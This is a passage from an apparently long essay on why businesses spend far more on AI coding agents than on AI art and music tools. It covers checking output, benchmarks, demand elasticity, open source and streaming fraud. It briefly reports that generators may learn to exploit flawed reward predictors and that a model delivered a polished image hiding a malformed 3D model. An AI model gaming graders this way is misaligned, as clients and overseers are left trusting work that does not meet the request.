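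Any extra work a tool creates for other people also has to be subtracted from the time it saves. If a developer saves five hours but a colleague spends three more as a result, the company has saved two. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but time spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output.

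Programmers probably saved much more time in 2026 than in 2024, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Sellers also captured a larger share of the value. Anthropic's heaviest Claude Code users on business plans each cost their employers up to about $1,500 a month. If such a developer's output doubles in value, the employer gains about $12,300 a month at average US pay, and the seller receives 12% of that gain, compared with 0.6% for Copilot at its $19 fee.

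### How much time artists save

The evidence on artists is thinner. The most useful study is probably Zhou and Lee's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), which covered more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who took up image generators posted about 25% more works, and viewers became about 50% more likely to mark a work as a favourite. The artists chose whether to use the generators, so some of the increase may reflect their enthusiasm. A count of posted works also doesn't measure how long the artists worked or what they earned.

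The 25% gain is almost the same as the 26% gain in the Copilot field experiments. Both results are from before 2025 and they measure different things, but they are not evidence that the early tools helped programmers proportionally more. For a graphic designer on average US pay, 25% more output is worth about $1,470 a month, less than half of the developer's $3,200. Nearly all of the difference comes from the developer's higher pay.

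With agents, programmers may now save more time than artists do, but comparable recent figures for artists are hard to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that AI speeds up some animation tasks but doesn't estimate by how much. Nearly all the creative professionals in Anthropic's interviews said that AI saved them time, which could mean anything from ten minutes to ten hours a week.

A generator can also speed up only part of many artists' work. Most craft and fine artists spend their time and effort selling their work and building a reputation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Suppose an illustrator spends 15 hours a week drawing and 25 finding clients, sending invoices and answering emails. An image generator that halves her drawing time saves her 7.5 hours, or less than a fifth of her week. A song generator saves even less time for musicians who earn their living on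 stage or in church, because it doesn't shorten their performances.

Developers also have many duties besides writing code, including working out what users need. But a coding agent can plan, test and document a program in addition to writing it, so it can help with a larger share of a developer's job than a picture generator can of an illustrator's.

### Who pays for the hour

An employer commits in advance to paying for a developer's whole week. When a tool frees five hours of it, the company can fill them with other work for the same salary, so the company keeps the saving. It pays for the tool from a budget that already covers salaries, and a $200 subscription is small next to average developer pay of $12,300 a month.

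Employees' willingness to pay can be a poor guide to a tool's value. The median respondent in the 2026 survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, mainly because employers capture the value of employees' work.

A self-employed illustrator, by contrast, keeps the whole saving and can buy a tool without asking a manager, so she may be an eager customer when she has more commissions than she can handle. But she earns money from the hours she saves only if she can fill them with paid work. Five hours a week at $30 an hour are worth $600 a month if she fills them all. If she can fill only one of the five, they are worth $120, and a seller that captures 10% of that value earns $12 a month instead of $60.

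Many artists and musicians cannot count on filling their working hours. Musicians often find only part-time or intermittent work and may go for long periods without any, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many visual artists hold a second job because they cannot rely on sales of their art. Artists who are short of commissions need more customers, and making pictures faster does little to find them.

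Low income also limits what artists can spend. ASU for Life's *Craft Artists*, a careers page from Arizona State University, puts craft artists' median earnings at $17,389 a year, while the government's median for employed craft artists is $46,080. The university's figure probably includes people who work for themselves or part time, which would explain most of the difference. A tool that costs $30 a month takes 2% of the lower income, but costs a developer's employer only about 0.2% of an average developer's salary.

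But self-employment can explain only a modest part of the gap. Most graphic designers have an employer, and they earn $14.0 billion of the $17.0 billion paid to employees in the three visual occupations. Even if self-employed artists bought no tools, the expected ratio between coding and visual art would rise only from about 10 to 15. The argument matters more for music, where nearly half the workers are self-employed and many of the others work for churches and similar organisations.

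### Work that nobody did before

The formula assumes that a tool lets a known number of people do their existing work in less time. That was a fair description of code completion, but it fits agents less well because one developer can run several at once and do something else in the meantime. For this reason, some participants in METR's second trial could not say how long a task had taken them.

Spending on coding agents can grow with the amount of work they do, even if the number of programmers stays the same. At the payments company Stripe, agents called Minions each week produce more than 1,300 accepted changes that contain no human-written code, according to *Vibe Coding*. Each change uses computing power, however many developers Stripe employs.

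The heaviest users' bills are hard to explain unless agents also do work that would not otherwise have been done. If a seller charges $1,500 a month and captures 10% of the benefit, the benefit must be $15,000 a month, which is more than the average developer earns. Either sellers capture more than 10% from these customers or the agents do far more than replace the hours their users would have worked, and both are plausible. Even without any new work, an employer breaks even on a $1,500 bill if the agent saves 15 hours a month of working time at $100 an hour.

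A better formula adds a term for work that nobody would have done without the tool:

revenue = workers × share adopting × (hours saved × hourly cost + value of new work) × share captured

Work that nobody would have done without the tool is easy to overvalue. Suppose a company's expense system has a minor fault that would take a developer ten hours to fix, at a cost of $1,000. The fix is worth only $300 to the company, so nobody does it. If an agent can now do it for $20, the company gets $300 of value and the seller receives about 7% of that. Counting the job as ten hours saved would value it at $1,000, more than three times too high. The same mistake helps explain why METR's respondents reported a much larger increase in speed than in value.

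Labour costs still limit how much such a job can be worth. If the fix had been worth more than $1,000, the company could have paid a developer to make it. Expensive labour therefore leaves more jobs undone that agents could do, including some worth several hundred dollars each. How many of these jobs companies order once the price falls depends on demand.

Art also has jobs that go undone because they are not worth paying a person to do. A shoe shop would never pay a designer to draw 40 versions of a sale banner, but an image generator can make them for almost nothing. The manager then has to look through all 40 and pick one, and her time may well cost more than the extra versions are worth.

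## Checking the output: tests for code, judgment for art

A manager has to spend time looking through 40 sale banners, whereas a computer can do much of the work of checking generated code. This difference in verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably someone can tell whether output is right, may help explain why coding tools sell so well. It may also explain why their sales pulled so far ahead in 2026, which wage bills cannot.

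### What failed attempts cost

Generators often fail, and the user has to check the failures as well as the success. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of being right and takes *c* minutes to check, the user needs on average 1/*p* attempts and *c*/*p* minutes of checking.

Suppose a tool succeeds half the time at a task that would take a person an hour, so it needs two attempts on average. If an automatic test checks each attempt in one minute, checking takes two minutes in total. If a person needs 15 minutes to judge each attempt, checking takes 30 minutes, which is half the time the person would need to do the task.

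| Chance of success per attempt | One-minute test | 15-minute judgment | Ten-second glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 minutes | 19 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 50% | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 25% | 4 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 10% | 10 minutes | 150 minutes | 100 seconds |

At a 25% success rate, having a person judge the attempts takes as long as doing the task by hand, so the tool saves no time, while an automatic test still saves 56 minutes of the hour. Tests therefore matter most when a tool is unreliable. They also use a computer's time instead of a person's. An agent can test 30 attempts overnight, but judging them at 15 minutes each would take someone a whole working day.

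At a 50% success rate, the tool saves 58 minutes on the tested task and 30 on the judged one, so it is nearly twice as valuable for the tested task. That ratio falls within the factor of 1.3 to two in business spending that wage bills left unexplained. But the times are invented, so the match shows only that checking time could be large enough to matter.

The last column of the table is a problem for this explanation. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card can reject a bad one in seconds, faster than many software tests run. The burden of checking can't explain why people spend so little on such pictures. It matters more for a song, which takes about three minutes to hear, or for a poster on which a misspelled sponsor's name would be expensive.

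### Tests in use and in training

A coding agent runs its own code and corrects the errors, so its user may never see the broken versions. Programmers had been able to test code for decades, but the code completion tools sold in 2022 left them to run the code and fix it themselves. The arrival of tools that do this testing fits the timing of the boom much better than wages do.

Agents have been worse at checking pictures, video and sound. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested six AI agents on freelance projects, many of them in design, video and audio. Many of the failures occurred because agents could not check their work and fix mistakes, especially when they needed to look at or interact with something complex, such as a building design or a game. Nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, and another type of failure was a video that ran for eight seconds when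 the client had asked for eight minutes. An automatic check could have caught both faults, so even creative work has some properties that a computer can test.

A second agent can do some of the checking. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later round of tests on the same projects, in which a critic agent opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's instructions. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center, a research organisation that helped create the index, says this improved the results.

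Tests also help train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earned a reward. For code, the reward can be given for passing a test. If a company has 10,000 programming tasks and the model makes 100 attempts at each, computers can grade all one million attempts. At 15 minutes per attempt, people would need 250,000 hours to grade them, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person.

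No test can measure whether a song is moving. Developers can ask people which of two outputs they prefer, train another model to predict the answers, and use its predictions as the reward for training the generator. This costs little, but the generator may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. People also often disagree about which output is better. When Mazeika and colleagues had graders compare deliverables from two agents, with a tie as a third option, the graders agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

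An automatic judge can pass work that human graders would reject, as happened when the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human graders. The center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human graders' 3.3%, then tried it on two new models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be useful for comparing them. But a model trained using this judge could be rewarded for work that clients would refuse. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A grader had to open the 3D file to notice this.

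Quality is hard to grade in programming as well. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, found this when it built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that they could improve pass/fail tests by checking whether the tests had classified each solution correctly. For readability and style, they needed scoring guides, and each task's author wrote four solutions of different quality to check that better code got higher scores.

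### Changing one thing at a time

A programmer who dislikes one line of generated code can change only that line, then run the existing tests to see whether anything else broke. For a long time, it was much harder to change just one thing in a generated picture or song. An image generator works on the whole picture at once, so a user who asked for the same scene with a red coat instead of a blue one might also get a different face and a different street. Changing one word of a lyric could produce a new performance of the whole song.

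Generating a new picture each time takes many attempts when a client has many requirements. Suppose a poster has to meet ten of them, and the generator has an independent 80% chance of meeting each. All ten will be right only 11% of the time, so the designer needs about nine pictures on average. The first picture will have two faults on average. If she can fix one fault without changing the rest, and each fix also works 80% of the time, she needs an average of only 2.5 small edits.

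Editing tools have closed part of this gap. Photoshop's Generative Fill, which Adobe introduced in 2023, redraws only the area that a user selects. In music, Mazeika and colleagues found that agents could match professionals in 2025 at separating a track's vocals from its accompaniment, which lets a producer change one and keep the other. But Scale AI, the data company that helped create the index, concluded from the same results that AI failed at jobs that required complex editing, though it could make some images, audio and code from scratch at a professional level.

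In one project from the 2026 tests, a client wanted only the stone in an engagement ring design changed, from an emerald cut to a marquise cut. The client asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional because the prongs around the stone were crude.

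In the same tests, the agents could use more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models and Inkscape for drawings. Such programs offer another way to gain control, because their files can keep objects separate, so a person can move a lamp or recolour a coat without generating the picture again. This makes an Inkscape drawing closer to source code than the output of an image generator is. By 2026 a user could often change one part of a generated picture, but there was still no easy way to test whether the new version was what the client wanted.

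### Menlo's explanation

Menlo Ventures says that coding and chatbots account for 76% of business spending on AI applications because they give agents an environment to act in, workflows to learn and results they can verify. It has shown only that the spending and these three conditions occur together. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that coding agents sell because they work well.

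Chatbots weaken the argument. They account for about a third of the total, and much of what people ask them for can't be tested automatically. A manager who asks for a tactful email to an angry customer has to read the result and judge it, as she would a picture. Companies will evidently spend large sums on tools whose output is hard to verify automatically, as long as many employees use them and can judge each answer quickly.

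The explanation works better if it is limited to coding agents. Their sales grew once models could act on test results for long periods, and each repair uses computing power that the seller can charge for. But the explanation combines three conditions, and design work now meets the first two at least partly, since agents can operate design software and follow a studio's usual steps. If the third condition, verification, explains the difference in sales, the tests for code have to be good.

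### Passing a test and being fit to use

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of progress in AI coding. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems. A model's solution had to pass tests that failed before the fix, as well as tests that checked whether the rest of the program still worked.

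OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. The flawed problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%.

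Models had also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, and on some tasks all three could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's wording. OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire a benchmark that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history, but the evidence against its own model makes the criticism more credible. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

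SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement, was also flawed. The pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks, which was possible because some tests accepted incomplete solutions.

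Even a sound test can miss much that matters to a program's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have rejected about half the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. Some of the changes were badly written, and others broke something else or did not solve the original problem.

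The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although their projects had already adopted all of them. So programmers disagree about what good code is, much as art directors disagree about what makes a good cover. METR's study covers models only up to late 2025, and the models could not respond to reviewers' comments, whereas human programmers normally can.

Tests are still valuable even if half of the code that passes them is unusable. Suppose half of an agent's attempts pass a one-minute test, and a maintainer would accept half of those after a 15-minute review. One acceptable change then takes four attempts on average, with four minutes of testing and 30 minutes of review. Without the test, the maintainer would review all four attempts, which would take an hour. The test saves nearly half of the checking time, but most of the remaining time is spent on human judgment.

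Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and grading rules for the projects they maintain. A change that breaks an essential rule gets zero, and other changes earn points for quality. One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and the other lines by the old route. The program printed the same text, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could have split the warning in two.

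The second version is stricter. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks with 43% more essential rules and shows how models perform when a user's instructions are incomplete. For example, a user may report a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at its launch in October 2026, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November. (The scores combine points for quality, so 49.1% is not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept.)

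Coding agents were bringing in billions of dollars while still scoring well below 100% on work like this, so their customers must be paying for some code that needs review. A software company already has reviewers, version histories and a way to undo a bad change, which makes it easier to use an agent that is often wrong.

### What the Remote Labor Index shows about creative work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that most benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. Progress in art and design can therefore be harder to see than progress in code. The Remote Labor Index is an exception. Its 240 projects are real commissions, mostly from the freelance site Upwork. On average, a professional took 28.9 hours and charged $633 for each one. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

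The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to results published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

An overall score could hide a failure in art if the models did well only on the other projects. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* reports that video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio, architecture and product design make up 69% of the index. Even if Fable 5.2 had completed every project outside those categories, which is very unlikely, that would account for only 31 of its 41.3 percentage points. The other 10.3 would have to come from the design and media categories, so it must have completed at least about 15% of the projects in them, and probably far more.

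The few successes in 2025 also suggest that creative work is within reach. Mazeika and colleagues say these were mostly creative projects, especially in audio and images. Agents matched or beat professionals at making sound effects for a retro video game, and at some advertisements and logos. They did worse on projects with many parts that had to fit together. For example, an agent might deliver several views of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

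The Center for AI Safety's examples show similar limits at a later stage. Fable 5's animated advertisement for a tree-care company was smoother than earlier models' attempts and followed the voiceover better, and its floor plans were more accurate. But no client would have accepted the advertisement, the floor plans or the ring as finished work. The Center also found that models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

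Graders for the index took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a deliverable was acceptable. If 41.3% of attempts succeed, a client who judged that quickly would spend about 28 minutes checking per success, or less than 2% of the time the average project took a professional. Real clients would probably need longer, since they would not have a finished human version for comparison. Trying again also helps little if a model can't do the job. Still, checking time looks like a small obstacle for large commissions.

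Attempting such projects can cost more than checking the results. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, and 15.8% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, an acceptable result could cost as much as $949, compared with an average price of $633 when a person did the work. A 41.3% success rate at the same spending limit would lower that to at most $363, but half of the projects in the index had cost $200 or less when a person did them.

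The jump to 41.3% came in November, after Menlo's September spending estimates. Low spending on design agents up to that point may partly reflect how often they failed, and they probably improved more slowly because there was no easy test for taste. The lack of a test explains much less about spending on simple pictures, which image generators already made well and buyers could judge in seconds.

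## What happens to demand when production gets cheaper

Low spending on simple pictures may have more to do with demand. A tool's earnings depend partly on how much more of its output buyers want when the price falls. A company that can get software at half the old cost may order nearly three times as much, but a music fan doesn't gain any listening hours when twice as many songs are available.

### Price elasticity and total spending

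Price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each one per cent change in price. Quantity normally rises when price falls, so economists usually drop the minus sign. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, then

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *e*)

Suppose the price halves. At an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 2.83 times as much, so they spend 41% more. At an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.41 times as much and spend 29% less.

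| Elasticity | Total spending if the price halves | Total spending if the price falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | down 29% | down 68% |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 41% | up 216% |

A toolmaker's revenue is total spending in its market multiplied by its share of that spending. Suppose two markets start at $100 million each, with demand elasticities of 1.5 and 0.5, and toolmakers end up with 10% of each. If prices halve, toolmakers earn $14.1 million in the first market and $7.1 million in the second. If prices fall by 90%, they earn $31.6 million and $3.2 million. Elasticity therefore matters more as production gets cheaper, which would fit a sales gap that widened as coding agents improved.

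Toolmakers can still do well in a shrinking market, since a company that sold nothing there before is better off with $7.1 million. A price cut can also raise a product's share of use while its share of spending falls. 岳 reports that open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run, cost about a third as much per token in September 2026 as a year earlier. Their share of US companies' token use rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%.

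Most tools make only part of a product cheaper. If writing code is 40% of a project's cost and a tool halves that part, the whole project costs 20% less. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, companies then order 40% more projects but spend only 12% more in total.

### Why companies may want more software

Every company needs some software built around its own operations. A bakery chain's program for ordering flour has to fit its suppliers, tills and delivery rounds, so it is of little use to a dental practice. Most companies that employ programmers also have a list of requested fixes and features that nobody has had time for. New software creates more programming work, whereas a menu illustration rarely leads to another illustration. A booking page, for example, soon needs a link to the payment system, and somebody has to update it when that system changes.

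Menlo's figures and US wage bills give a rough estimate of how elastic demand for software is. Between 2025 and September 2026, annual business spending on coding tools rose by about $30 billion, or 10% of the $301 billion that US developers, programmers and testers earn. If employers' total spending on programmers stayed the same and the cost of producing software halved, a 10% rise in spending implies an elasticity of about 1.14. If the cost fell by only a fifth, it implies 1.43. Both figures are probably too high, because Menlo's estimate is worldwide and the wage bill is not. But the elasticity could rise over time, since companies may need several years to find uses for cheaper code.

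In the same figures, revenue from coding tools grew 7.7-fold, mostly because the tools took a larger share of the combined spending on tools and US programmers. Their share rose from 1.4% to about 10%, a factor of seven, while the combined spending grew by a factor of only 1.1.

Hiring also helps show how demand responds to lower costs. If a tool doubles each programmer's output and halves the cost of software, the hours of programming that companies need will change by the same percentage as spending, rising 41% at an elasticity of 1.5 and falling 29% at 0.5. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) examines 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub. The dates of each firm's regular GitHub contract reviews were set before Copilot existed, and firms with earlier dates tended to adopt Copilot sooner. Comparing firms with early and late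 dates therefore separates the tool's effect from the tendency of fast-growing firms to buy it more readily.

Among firms that adopted because of an early review, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. This figure is unrelated to the 29% in the elasticity example. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is only 0.2% of these firms' average workforce of 8,000, and the study found no change in the number of technical staff or in departures. The decline was mainly in junior jobs that consist largely of writing code.

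Flat employment alongside higher output would suggest an elasticity near one, and these firms show no sign of the expansion that an elasticity of 1.5 would bring. The evidence is limited, though, because the data end in June 2025, before most companies had agents, and the estimates cover only about a year after each review. Firms that can produce more software with the same staff may also take longer than that to decide what to build.

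### Which budgets the money came from

Menlo Ventures argues that AI is enlarging the software market, citing the 55% of added AI spending in 2026 that came from new budgets. Another 22% came from software budgets and about 23% from labour and other budgets, according to SaaStr. If the 55% figure is right, about $79 billion of the $144 billion increase came from new budgets, and total spending rose. The survey question covered all AI, so the share for coding may be different.

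A new AI budget does not always mean additional spending. SaaStr says it paid for its own agents with money from jobs it left unfilled. A larger company might do the same by creating an AI budget and quietly hiring fewer people, and its managers could truthfully call the AI money new. Raymond and Dillon's results suggest that some firms reduced hiring in this way.

Some of the money also came at the expense of other software. Menlo estimates that AI reduced growth in sales of subscription business software from 13% to 11%, or by roughly $12 billion a year. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* finds further signs of this shift in purchasing records from Zip, which manages business buying. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, describes growth in human-resources and customer-service software as stagnant. It suspects that usage charges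 are replacing fees per employee faster than new AI spending can make up for the lost fees. These losses are small compared with the growth in AI spending, so Menlo's broad conclusion is plausible, but 55% is best read as an upper estimate of the new money.

### Building software instead of buying it

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share was 41% in technology companies and 17% in the public and social sector.

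Such decisions raise toolmakers' revenue even if nobody wants more software. Suppose a retailer pays $20,000 a year for an image editor that it uses only to crop photographs and remove backgrounds. An agent builds a replacement for $3,000, and upkeep costs $2,000 a year. Over three years the retailer spends $9,000 instead of $60,000, a drop of 85%, and the agent's seller gains a customer. McKinsey's finding therefore gives more support to the idea that coding agents take business from other software than to the idea that cheaper code increases total spending on software.

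The retailer may have missed some costs, too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists the costs that a fair comparison should include. For bought software, these are the subscription, connecting the product to other systems, and the difficulty of leaving later. For software built in-house, they are checking the program, moving data into it, hosting it, maintaining it and dealing with failures. Malo and colleagues found no general move away from bought software so far. Bought software's share of US investment had risen, and installations of the commercial products they tracked had grown.

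Many companies already preferred to build their own software before agents became common. Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) reports a survey of 830 technology decision-makers in which 56.0% wanted to build most of their applications in-house, compared with 56.6% six months earlier. Agents have made building in-house cheaper without changing this preference.

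### More code, more apps and hardly any more downloads

Programmers and their agents are producing more code. Monthly commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests (proposals to change a program). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that this was about six times the number in March, and that agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. These figures imply that total pull requests more than doubled in six months and that people also started more of them.

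Volume is a poor measure of demand. An agent that keeps retrying a task uses more tokens without finishing proportionately more work, as THE Journal points out. Malo and colleagues cite a finding by Demirer and others that AI tools raised the number of commits more than the number of finished releases.

Phone apps show what can happen when software is made for the general public. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025. Almost 560,000 more were added in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Yet downloads had grown by only 2%, TechSpot (2026) reports, because people had little phone space or free time left for more apps. Apps made for the public therefore have to compete for attention as songs do, unlike a bakery's ordering system, which doesn't need to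 attract anyone outside the bakery.

### How cheap code could weaken open source

Much new software contains open-source packages, which their developers publish for others to use for free. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to these packages when people rely on vibe coding, which means describing a program and letting an agent build it.

A developer in the model invests in writing a package before knowing how good it will be, and then decides whether to publish and maintain it. Publishing is worthwhile only if enough people use the package directly, because direct users read its documentation, report faults and may hire the author or buy a paid version. Agents make packages cheaper to develop and easier to use, which encourages new ones. But they also take away the rewards authors get from direct users. If authors earn money only from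 direct users, this loss outweighs the savings in development in the long run. Authors publish fewer packages, average quality falls, and users end up worse off despite having better tools.

In the model, the benefit to users is

benefit = average quality × ease of use × (number of packages)^(1/σ)

where σ, which is greater than one, measures how easily one package can replace another. Suppose σ is 2, agents make packages 20% easier to use, and the number of packages falls by 40%. If quality stays the same, the benefit is 1.2 × √0.6, or 0.93 times what it was, a loss of 7%. A fall in quality would make the loss larger.

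The result depends on who uses the agents. If only professional programmers use them and other people still use the packages directly, authors keep their rewards, and in the model the number and quality of packages rise. Authors could also find other ways to earn money, but under plausible assumptions they would need almost as much per user as they get now.

Tailwind, a popular package for designing web pages, fits the gloomier case. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though more people than ever were using it. This is limited evidence for the model, since one company's troubles can have many causes and the model concerns the long run. A shortage of good packages would also reduce what companies gain from cheap code more than what they spend on it, because an agent that can't find a good package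 has to write more of the program itself, and the customer pays for the extra tokens.

### Songs and the hours in a day

A recorded song is a non-rival good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. Millions of people can enjoy the same song, and a copy has cost almost nothing for decades. The bakery's program is also non-rival, but few people outside the bakery have any use for a copy.

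A streaming subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten songs as for 1,000, so one more song is already free. If a generator cuts the cost of making a song from $5,000 to 5 cents, the subscriber still pays the same fee and has no more time to listen. Someone who listens for two hours every day has time for about 14,600 three-minute plays a year, and many of those will go to old favourites. New songs still compete with songs from 1975, while a payroll program from that year would be useless to almost any company today.

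In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers in such markets earn most of the money. Listeners do not accept several mediocre songs as a substitute for one great one, and recording lets a singer reach a million people with the same effort as a thousand, so small differences in quality can produce very large differences in income. Before recording, the second-best singer in the country could fill a hall whenever the best was in another town, but once both make records, most people can listen to the best.

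Koren and colleagues' model contains a similar effect, since a package's number of users depends on its quality raised to the power σ. If σ were 10 for songs, a song 10% better than another would get 2.6 times as many listeners, and a song half as good would get about a thousandth as many. A million songs of half the average quality would then attract about as many listeners as 1,000 average ones. The value of 10 is invented, but any high value gives the same pattern. Open-source code also shows this pattern, with only 10.3 million of about 125 million GitHub projects ever having received a star, the site's mark of approval.

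A generated song may be good enough to become a worldwide hit, but most of its listeners would otherwise have played something else, and their subscriptions would cost the same.

### How streaming services share out the money

Streaming services pay royalties from a finite pool, as WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, explains. They share it out by usage, according to the law firm Venable (2026). In a simple version, 1,000 subscribers pay $10 each and the service sets aside $7,000 for royalties. If they play a million songs in a month, each play earns 0.7 cents. If a fraudster then uploads generated tracks and has bots play them 250,000 times, the pool stays almost the same, so each play earns 0.56 cents. The fraudster collects $1,400, and everyone else's royalties fall by 20%.

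Deezer, a French streaming service, detects AI-generated tracks and publishes how many it receives. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports its latest figures. The earlier ones come from WIPO, Venable, Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

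| Date | AI tracks received per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | not given |
| Later in 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | less than 3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The 90,000 tracks that arrive in one day would take half a year to play without a break, at three minutes each. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that Deezer now plans to delete tracks that nobody has played for months.

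Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. It excludes the fraudulent plays it detects from royalty payments. If the 85% still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if they worry about fraud.

The contrast between half of uploads and under 1% of genuine listening exaggerates how little people want AI music. Uploads are all new, whereas streams include every old song in the catalogue, and most new songs by human musicians also find few listeners. Many listeners say they dislike AI music, but Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already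 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, though one track in a collection of 500 would account for little listening.

If Deezer is typical, genuine listening to AI songs would earn roughly $50 million to $140 million of the $31.7 billion that recorded music brings in each year. That is less than half of Suno's $300 million run rate. Most of Suno's customers must therefore be paying because they enjoy making songs, or because they hope for an audience they don't get. A song for somebody's wedding is made to order, much like a company's software, and demand for such songs has probably grown enormously now that they cost so little. But few people paid musicians to write them before, so even a large percentage increase adds little money.

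### Advertisements, product photographs and game scenery

Businesses also order a lot of custom art. A furniture shop cannot use a rival's photograph of a sofa, and a game needs castles that match each other. Demand for this work could be as elastic as demand for code.

Some evidence suggests that demand for pictures may grow as they get cheaper to make. When McKinsey asked where AI had raised revenue, respondents named marketing and sales more often than any other part of the business, including software engineering. A shop that earns more from extra advertisements has a reason to order more of them, perhaps with a different picture for each town or age group. But marketing and sales also includes emails, phone calls and customer lists, so pictures may have contributed little to the added revenue.

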